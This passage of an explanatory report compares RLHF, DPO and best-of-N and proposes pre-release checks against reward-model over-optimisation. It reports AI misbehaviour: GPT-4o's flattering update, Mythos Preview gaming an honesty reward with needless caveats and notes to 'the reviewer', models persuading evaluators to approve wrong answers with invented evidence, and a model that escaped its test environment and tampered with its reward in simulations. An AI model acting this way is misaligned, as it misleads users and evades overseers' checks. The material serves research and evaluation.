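With real language models, neither the reward model nor the policy is likely to be perfect, so the theorems alone don't predict which method will do better. Shi and colleagues argue that RLHF should usually do better when the models are the same size, for much the same reason as Swamy and colleagues give. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to estimate, at each word, how good the possible continuations are.

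The predictions were tested on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and lost when the reward model's training was severely restricted. With both restrictions, RLHF lost again, probably because the reward model was more limited than the policy.

RLHF may also have an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-word answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features matter to the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of the reward model can shrink like $(k \log d)/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. But achieving this rate requires a search for the relevant features that isn't practical at scale. A faster method has an error guarantee, but it is too loose to prove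 an advantage over DPO in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. In the GPT-2 tests, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that DPO can also fail because it measures progress relative to the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a bad answer 100 times as often as a good one. Training that reduces the ratio to 10 lowers DPO's loss, even though the model still writes the bad answer far more often. They prove that DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent if the best RLHF policy doesn't give the answers people preferred a higher probability than the ones they rejected.

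### DPO can over-optimise too

Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, using Pythia policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most of the largest policies peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest policy over-optimised soonest, and IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted the win rate, so a falling loss doesn't show that the policy is still improving.

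The cause differs from that in PPO. DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each ranked pair, so it doesn't directly constrain answers that nobody ranked. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, two labellers disagree about which is better, and nobody ranks a third answer, C. A policy that writes A and B half the time each minimises the loss, but so does one that almost always writes C and writes A and B equally rarely, however bad C is.

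Tang and colleagues found that offline training made even the preferred answers in the dataset less probable, which leaves more probability for answers outside it. PPO would at least sample some of those answers, and the reward model would score them. This protects the policy if the scores are roughly right but harms it if they are too high.

### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Best-of-N and PPO can use the same reward model, so comparing them isolates the effect of training the policy. Ivison and colleagues tested four reward models with both methods on the Tulu 2 policy. The starting model scored 46.0 on GSM8K and 5.0 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to reference answers.

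| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixed data | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixed data | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

Best-of-16 did better than PPO in every maths comparison and worse in every chat comparison. PPO trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so its maths skills had to carry over from other tasks, whereas best-of-16 applied the reward model directly to each maths problem. With targeted prompts, PPO reached at most 62% on maths, still below best-of-16's 67%. PPO's lead on chat is partly due to the judge, GPT-4, which also produced the UltraFeedback labels.

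Best-of-N is less sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Malik et al. and Ma et al. both found reward models that helped with best-of-16 but helped little or did harm with PPO.

Its main weakness is that it can only return what the starting model writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this limit in terms of coverage. For a good policy $\pi_g$ that serves as the target,

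$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_g}\!\left[\frac{\pi_g(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A high $C$ means that the starting model rarely writes the answers that the good policy would give. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of choosing answers has cases where it falls short of the good policy by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. If the good policy always gives an answer that the starting model writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. An error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then leave the method at least 0.05 short of the good policy, however much computation the developer uses.

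Best-of-N comes close to this limit only with a well-chosen $N$, and only if no good answer is extremely rare. A 95% chance of finding an answer that the starting model writes 1% of the time requires 299 samples. But those samples are just as likely to include a defective answer that the model also writes 1% of the time, and the reward model might rank the defective answer higher. In one of the paper's experiments on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew.

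Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer. Its results don't get worse as $N$ grows, but the developer has to choose how strong the limit should be instead of choosing $N$.

Reinforcement learning makes more sense when good answers are rare and the service has many users. Training can make a rare answer common, and the model then generates one answer per reply instead of 16 or 299. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward than best-of-N.

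### Several reward models

Two reward models can rank every test pair the same way and still score the policy's new answers differently. In the earlier example where the longer answer was better in every ranked pair, one reward model might learn to count words and another to reward useful detail. Both would rank the test pairs the same way, but they would score a padded 400-word answer very differently.

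An ensemble uses this disagreement by scoring each answer with several reward models and taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests ensembles with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, and finds that they reduce over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), finds that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because their members share some mistakes.

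Averaging can't remove a shared mistake. If each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and an independent part with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}$$

If shared and independent errors contribute equally to a reward model's variance, averaging five models reduces the total variance by 40%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 50% because the shared errors remain. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove shared errors either. It exposes nearly all of the mistakes if each of the five models overrates a different 1% of answers. But if all five learned from the same labels that confident answers are better, they overrate the same answers and the lowest score is still too high.

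Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models penalises an excellent answer whenever one member underrates it, so the policy may learn to write safe but mediocre answers. Members that start from different pretrained models should share fewer mistakes than members that start from the same one, but they still share the labellers' biases.

### Repeated rounds

People can correct shared mistakes by ranking the policy's new answers. In the length example, they would see the 400-word answers after the first round and rank them lower, and the next reward model would learn that longer isn't always better. This is the main advantage of the full loop over a single pass of either RLHF or DPO.

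*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates such rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but it never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. The most robust approach was to restart from the original policy in each round, using the improved reward model. Restarting discards flaws the policy learned from earlier reward models, but also useful progress, which limits how far the policy can improve.

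The simulation leaves out the main expense, which is paying people to rank new answers in every round. The gold model also scores answers consistently and doesn't make the same systematic errors as the proxy, so rounds with real labellers may help less. Repeated rounds don't require PPO. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method is effectively online if a developer keeps refreshing its data.

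### Conditions that favour each method

| Condition | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers is much easier than writing them, and comparisons are limited | Separate reward model with fresh answers | Advantage of 10 to 12 points on summaries (Swamy and colleagues) |
| The reward model can represent the true reward, but the policy can't represent the ideal policy | RLHF | Proof, and tests on GPT-2 (Shi and colleagues) |
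| Unlabelled prompts match the target task, and the reward model is strong | RLHF | GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% (Ivison and colleagues) |
| People can rank the policy's new answers | Repeated rounds | Less over-optimisation, with gains levelling off after three rounds (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*) |
| The policy can represent the ideal policy, but the reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO | Proof, and tests on GPT-2 (Shi and colleagues) |
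| The prompts for reinforcement learning differ from the ranked prompts | DPO, unless tests show that the reward model copes | PPO scored 58.9 and DPO 64.1 in one run (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Judging is about as hard as writing | DPO | Little or no gain from online training on two tasks (Swamy and colleagues) |
| The reward model suits the policy badly but ranks its answers well | Best-of-N | Best-of-16 improved results where PPO gained little or did harm (Malik and colleagues; Ma and colleagues) |
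| The starting model often writes good answers, and extra computation per reply is affordable | Best-of-N with a moderate $N$ | Proof that coverage limits the result and that a large $N$ can hurt (Huang and colleagues) |
| The preference data reward the wrong qualities | The starting model | PPO and DPO both fell below it on Chatbot Arena votes (Ivison and colleagues) |

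## Has this happened in realistic training runs and released products?

Yes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, because it flattered users too much. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a new model that had learned to game its rewards. Neither company has published measurements that link the decline to a particular reward. Experiments provide better measurements, but their conditions are less like those of a commercial product.

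### Summaries that people stopped liking

OpenAI found as early as 2020 that people liked a model's output less once it was over-optimised. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward was the score from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries, minus a KL penalty.

At moderate strength, the method worked. Labellers preferred summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only on example summaries, the figure was 43%.

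To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, the researchers trained policies against an earlier version of it, using different KL penalties. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked more, but with further optimisation their preference fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

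The paper plots this curve without listing the percentages, but it lists some of the distances. Policies trained with a penalty $\beta$ of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 were 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model, so halving the penalty multiplied the distance by five. One heavily optimised policy was 250 nats away. The final policies, which used a newer reward model, were 14 and 18 nats away.

Stiennon and colleagues point to the reward model's limited capacity and to response shift, since people had compared only a narrow range of summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. The reward model had seen few human-written examples above that level.

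The damage is obvious in the over-optimised summaries. In one post, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing.

The researchers also had people compare the new policies' summaries, which added about 17,600 comparisons for the next reward model, about half of them between two summaries from the same PPO policy. On pairs from the trained policies, the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. The agreement between labellers and ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, fell from about 57% on the starting models' summaries to about 50% on the trained policies' summaries.

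### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update mattered more because it reached the public. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users haven't rated the answers that a policy writes during training, so OpenAI must have predicted the ratings somehow, presumably with a learned model, but it doesn't describe the method.

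A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, but not whether the answer was right or the advice turned out well. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may click thumbs-up on an encouraging answer and regret quitting months later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the new reward, together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a frank one, and three separate changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.2. Training still favours the frank answer after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training makes it more common.

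OpenAI often tests changes separately before combining them. The changes in this update, which included fresher data and a different use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release but did not test it for flattery.

Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, for instance about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

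The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The checks before release had given mixed signals, most of them favourable.

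| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Live comparison (A/B test) with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The live comparison was poorly suited to catching this problem because one of its measures was the same kind of click that the new reward used. If users click to approve of flattery, training on those clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts them shows an improvement. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but people who enjoy flattery may make those results look better too.

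OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than the unease of some experts, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account establishes that the update added the click-based reward, that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one, and that the usual checks didn't stop the release. The cause is less certain. OpenAI's first statement blamed short-term feedback. Its second, from 2 May, gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed and said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory made flattery worse in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement reports the weights of the different rewards, how often the model flattered users before and after the update, or any training run without the click-based reward.

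The episode also doesn't match either of the two harms exactly. OpenAI compared the update with the previous release, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The update was worse than that release, but OpenAI's statements don't show whether it was worse than the model before any reinforcement learning, or worse than a model trained on the same data with a simpler method.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to give experts' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. For training, it promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy.

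### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

People can recognise flattery once they look for it. A wrong answer that convinces the person checking it is a harder problem, because the human labels are then wrong too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest of its tests, so no learned reward model was involved.

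People then judged whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
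| Reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. The next reward model, if trained on their judgements, could have learned to prefer wrong answers. Repeated rounds of labelling could then reinforce its mistakes instead of correcting them.

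The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

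The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The reward seems to matter, since the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were rewarded for actual correctness instead.

However, the reading task was less realistic than it seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The policy received only the beginning, and GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument. In their reruns of the original setup, the policy gave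 the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

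The original paper's first author replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was true. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the policy's input in the programming task cut off about a third of the problems, which could also have distorted the result.

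The measurements of human error are still valid, because people did approve more of the wrong outputs. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. It suggests that training against a reward model that lacks the information needed to evaluate an answer can make a policy learn to persuade, and that people with only a few minutes to check may not notice.

### Legal responses without an answer

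Rewarding a model for sounding expert can make it stop answering questions. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Here too, the reward was a formula the researchers wrote, not a learned reward model. The formula counted legal citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. It imitates a reward model that has learned only what good legal writing looks like.

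The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, a clear case of the first harm.

The flat true reward hides the size of that fall. An answer earned +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, and gave no usable answer to the remaining 10%. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong:

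$$0.500 - 0.400 = 0.100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.072 - 0.037 = 0.035$$

A developer who watched only this average would have seen a small dip while the model stopped answering about nine questions in ten.

The immediate cause may have been a length limit. The formula increased the reward for longer responses up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which could then cut off the answer because the instructions told the model to put it last. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher limit would show. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but only about 35 responses contained an answer.

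The accuracy test exposed the failure, while the researchers' own warning score did not. They had designed it to measure how lawyerly a response looked, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish between them. The researchers also checked the format of the 12 case names they extracted from one set of responses. All 12 passed, but a format check can't show whether a case exists.

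The study used one model, one training run and a reward its designers knew was poor. It shows how badly a model can fail under such a reward, but not how often real reward models are this superficial.

### Three days of training that Anthropic discarded

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found a problem while training a model called Mythos Preview and rolled back three days of reinforcement learning in February 2026.

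One reward was meant to encourage honesty, but Mythos Preview repeatedly exploited it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. InstructGPT's long hedges, described earlier, may have had a similar origin. Mythos Preview also began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. This suited the few training tasks that mentioned a reviewer, but the habit spread to tasks that didn't.

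Once staff noticed these signs, they went back to a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training. Anthropic had been building tools to monitor for such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose tendency to game rewards the company had discovered only late in training.

Anthropic doesn't say whether a learned reward model supplied the honesty reward. A program can't easily check honesty, so a model probably judged it. That model could have been a general language model given written instructions rather than a reward model trained on people's preferences. The rollback is good evidence that reward hacking happens when leading models are trained, but it doesn't show that an inaccurate reward model caused the hacking.

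In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules it trains models on, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

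To test what training on such flaws could do, Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

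## Which checks before release would catch the harm?

The most direct check is a blind comparison in which people choose between the trained policy's answers to real user prompts and those of the starting model, a DPO model or best-of-N. This can reveal both harms, but only after the developer has paid for the training. Cheaper checks can stop a bad run sooner.

| Check | Failure it detects | Human comparisons | What it misses |
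|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: accuracy by topic | Prompt shift, weak topics | About 900 per topic | Errors on answers that the policy learns to write later |
| Before training: harmless edits | Scores that depend on wording, format or length | None | Biases that the edits leave in place |
| Before training: best-of-N with rising N | Errors among the highest-scoring answers | About 400 per value of N | Answers that the starting model almost never writes |
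| During training: accuracy on on-policy answers | Response shift | About 900 each time | Biases that labellers share |
| During training: independent judge's score against KL divergence | Over-optimisation | About 600, to check the judge | Biases that the judge shares with the reward model |
| Before release: blind comparison | Both harms | About 2,200 per pair of models | Rare failures, and errors that people don't notice |
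| Before release: tests of facts and flattery | Loss of qualities that the rankings don't reward | Few or none | Anything nobody thought to test |

### Accuracy on the prompts that users send

The test prompts should be a random sample of real traffic, collected with users' permission, because a hand-picked set covers only the topics somebody thought of. The developer of an unreleased product can take prompts from a pilot. Sorting the prompts by topic before anyone ranks an answer helps, because if 10% of prompts are medical, an unsorted sample would need about 9,000 prompts to include 900 medical ones.

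The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and people who did not label the training data rank them. If the reward model agrees with a share $a$ of $n$ rankings, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a reward model that is about 70% accurate, 900 ranked pairs give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many pairs. Covering five topics with 900 pairs each takes 4,500 rankings, or 150 hours at two minutes per ranking. A second person should also rank a few hundred of the pairs in each topic, to estimate the highest accuracy the model could score given the labelling errors.

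Developers can also calculate harm-aware accuracy, described earlier, from the same data if they add a few more samples per prompt. LeVine and colleagues tested an automatic detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it was too weak to replace the rankings.

### Which offline measures predict the result

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that accuracy on users' prompts is worth measuring. The researchers used nine popular reward models to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-ranked answer to each prompt with a random lower-ranked one, then trained a copy on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users compared answers without knowing which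 model wrote them. The copies and the untrained baselines received 12,190 votes in total.

The table shows the resulting Arena scores as win rates against the starting model, which scored 1178. The last column shows each reward model's average accuracy on five benchmarks at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Reward model | Arena score of policy | Implied win rate | Accuracy on checkable answers |
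|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 55% | 69% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 54% | 62% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 54% | 60% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 53% | 64% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 52% | 61% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 50% | 61% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 49% | 56% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 49% | 63% |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 49% | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve the language model. The scores have margins of error of about 10 points, so none of the four clearly made it worse.

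Pairwise accuracy on users' votes predicted these results best of the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored reward models mainly on their weakest categories, which fits the idea that training exploits whatever a reward model is worst at. How well a reward model put 20 language models in the right overall order had a correlation close to zero with the results. That order averages over thousands of comparisons, so it can be right even if many of the individual judgements that DPO learns from are wrong. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

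With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so 0.80 is no real improvement. The researchers also tried 12 measures in 12 domains, so the best one probably looks better than it is. The votes in the test came from the same website as the final votes and most of the training prompts. That overlap is a weakness in a general benchmark, but it supports testing a reward model on a product's own prompts and users. Similarly, in simulations by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they reworded more of the test prompts.

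Frick and colleagues caution that their findings apply to DPO with one starting model, and PPO may put different demands on a reward model.

Public benchmarks are still useful for discarding bad candidates with little effort, and newer ones are harder to pass by memorising. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are real user prompts that had not been published before, and Malik and colleagues checked the whole set for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Scores for individual skills are more informative than the average. The top reward model in the paper, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84% but scored 66% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

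### Edits that shouldn't change the ranking

Some tests of a reward model need no new labels. If both answers in a ranked pair are changed without altering their meaning, the original ranking should still hold. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the more adversarial changes.

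The table shows the results for a reward model that the researchers trained in the usual way.

| Category | Original | After all changes | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Tricky chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

The averages overstate the problem for ordinary use, because some changes were designed to mislead. One change labelled every line of the correct program "bad" and every line of the wrong program "good". The paraphrase column better reflects everyday variation.

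Every correct answer in RewardBench's maths section had its result in a box, and every wrong answer had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had come from recognising the format. A policy trained against such a reward model could earn more reward by boxing its answers, whether or not they were right.

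Training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases roughly halved the accuracy it lost on altered chat pairs. It also lowered accuracy on the original chat pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%, so a developer who looked only at the original pairs would have rejected the more robust model. Policies trained on the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reuses the benchmark to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

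Developers can test for length and flattery in the same way, by padding an answer with repetition or adding a compliment to the user. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state that a score shouldn't change with attributes unrelated to quality, which is the principle behind these tests. Their reward model keeps such attributes in a separate part of its internal representation, and they report that it was less sensitive to length and flattery.

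These tests take little effort to run, but they detect only inconsistent scoring. A reward model that always gives confident answers higher scores will still do so after a paraphrase.

### Best-of-N as a preview of over-optimisation

A developer can use best-of-N sampling to test the effect of stronger selection without training a policy. The developer samples 64 answers to each of 400 prompts and finds the answer with the highest reward model score among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare each winner with another random answer from the starting model. If their preference for the winners drops as $N$ rises, the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest.

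The earlier reward model, whose 1% defect barely lowered its pairwise accuracy, shows how sensitive this check is. The table shows how often people would prefer the winner if they always recognised the better answer.

| Samples (N) | Without the defect | With the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 65% |
| 16 | 78% | 67% |
| 64 | 85% | 45% |

With 400 comparisons the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the drop from 67% to 45% would be obvious. The whole check takes 1,200 comparisons and 25,600 generated answers. If a program can check the answers, no human raters are needed. Frick and colleagues ran the check this way with up to 32 answers per prompt, and on a coding benchmark many reward models' curves rose and then fell.

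Failing the best-of-64 check is a good reason to fix the reward model before training, but passing it is weaker evidence. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats, and policies trained with reinforcement learning often move much further from the initial model, although KL divergences from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. The check also can't detect a poor match between reward model and policy, like that of the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

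### Measurements during training

The reward model's accuracy is the first measurement to repeat once training starts, using pairs of answers from the current policy. With 900 pairs before training and 900 now, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so a fall from 70% to 65% would exceed it, but a fall to 68% wouldn't.

The reward model's agreement with labellers can fall even if the model hasn't got worse at its job, because the policy's answers to a prompt tend to become more alike as training continues, and people find them harder to rank too. If labellers agree with each other as often as before but the reward model agrees with them less, response shift is the more likely explanation.

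The second measurement is a plot of the proxy reward and an independent judge's score against KL divergence. A widening gap between the two scores indicates over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a policy only with the reward model that trained it.

The judge is usually another AI model, because people can't rank thousands of answers at every checkpoint. It may be no more accurate than the reward model. In the 2024 tests by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with about 68% of users' votes, and the best reward model agreed with 67%. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80%, below the best reward model's 84%, though it did much better on maths. An AI judge is useful because it makes different mistakes from the reward model, so it should come from a different model family and learn from different preference data.

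Human raters can check whether the policy has also learned to fool the judge. They compare about 300 pairs of responses from an early checkpoint and 300 from a late one, and the developer measures how often the judge agrees with them at each checkpoint. The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a drop from 75% agreement to 65% would mean that the judge's curve is no longer reliable.

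Counting particular habits, such as disclaimers or compliments, takes even less effort. Anthropic's staff discarded three days of training after noticing such habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help a developer find the reward responsible.

### How many blind comparisons are enough

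In the final comparison, each person sees two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. Each prompt should appear only once, because several judgements of the same prompt carry less information than judgements of different ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $w$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

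| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

The same numbers apply to losses, so 2,200 comparisons can also detect a win rate of 47%. Ties don't count towards the total. A target of 53% is sensible because outcomes in the Chatbot Arena experiment ranged only from 49% to 55%. Labelling errors also make the measured difference smaller than the real one. If each label has an 84% chance of being right, as in the InstructGPT calculation, a model's answers have to actually be better 54.4% of the time to win 53% of the votes.

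Testing the policy against the starting model, DPO and best-of-N takes 6,600 comparisons, or 220 hours at two minutes each. DPO and best-of-N must use the same preference data as PPO, and the developer should tune them about as carefully, because a poorly tuned DPO run makes PPO look better than it is.

If the trained policy writes longer answers, its wins may only reflect a preference for longer answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a second win rate that corrects for length.

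Developers should write down the rules for stopping and for release before they see the first result. If they test five checkpoints, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, they have up to a 23% chance of finding at least one "improvement" when nothing has improved. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and running the final comparison on another avoids this problem. Written rules also settle in advance what to do when the evidence conflicts, as it did for GPT-4o, when OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' unease.

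### Qualities that people may not reward

A blind comparison can't detect bad answers that people like. To test factual accuracy, the developer should use questions with known answers and count right, wrong and missing answers separately, for the reason the legal experiment showed.

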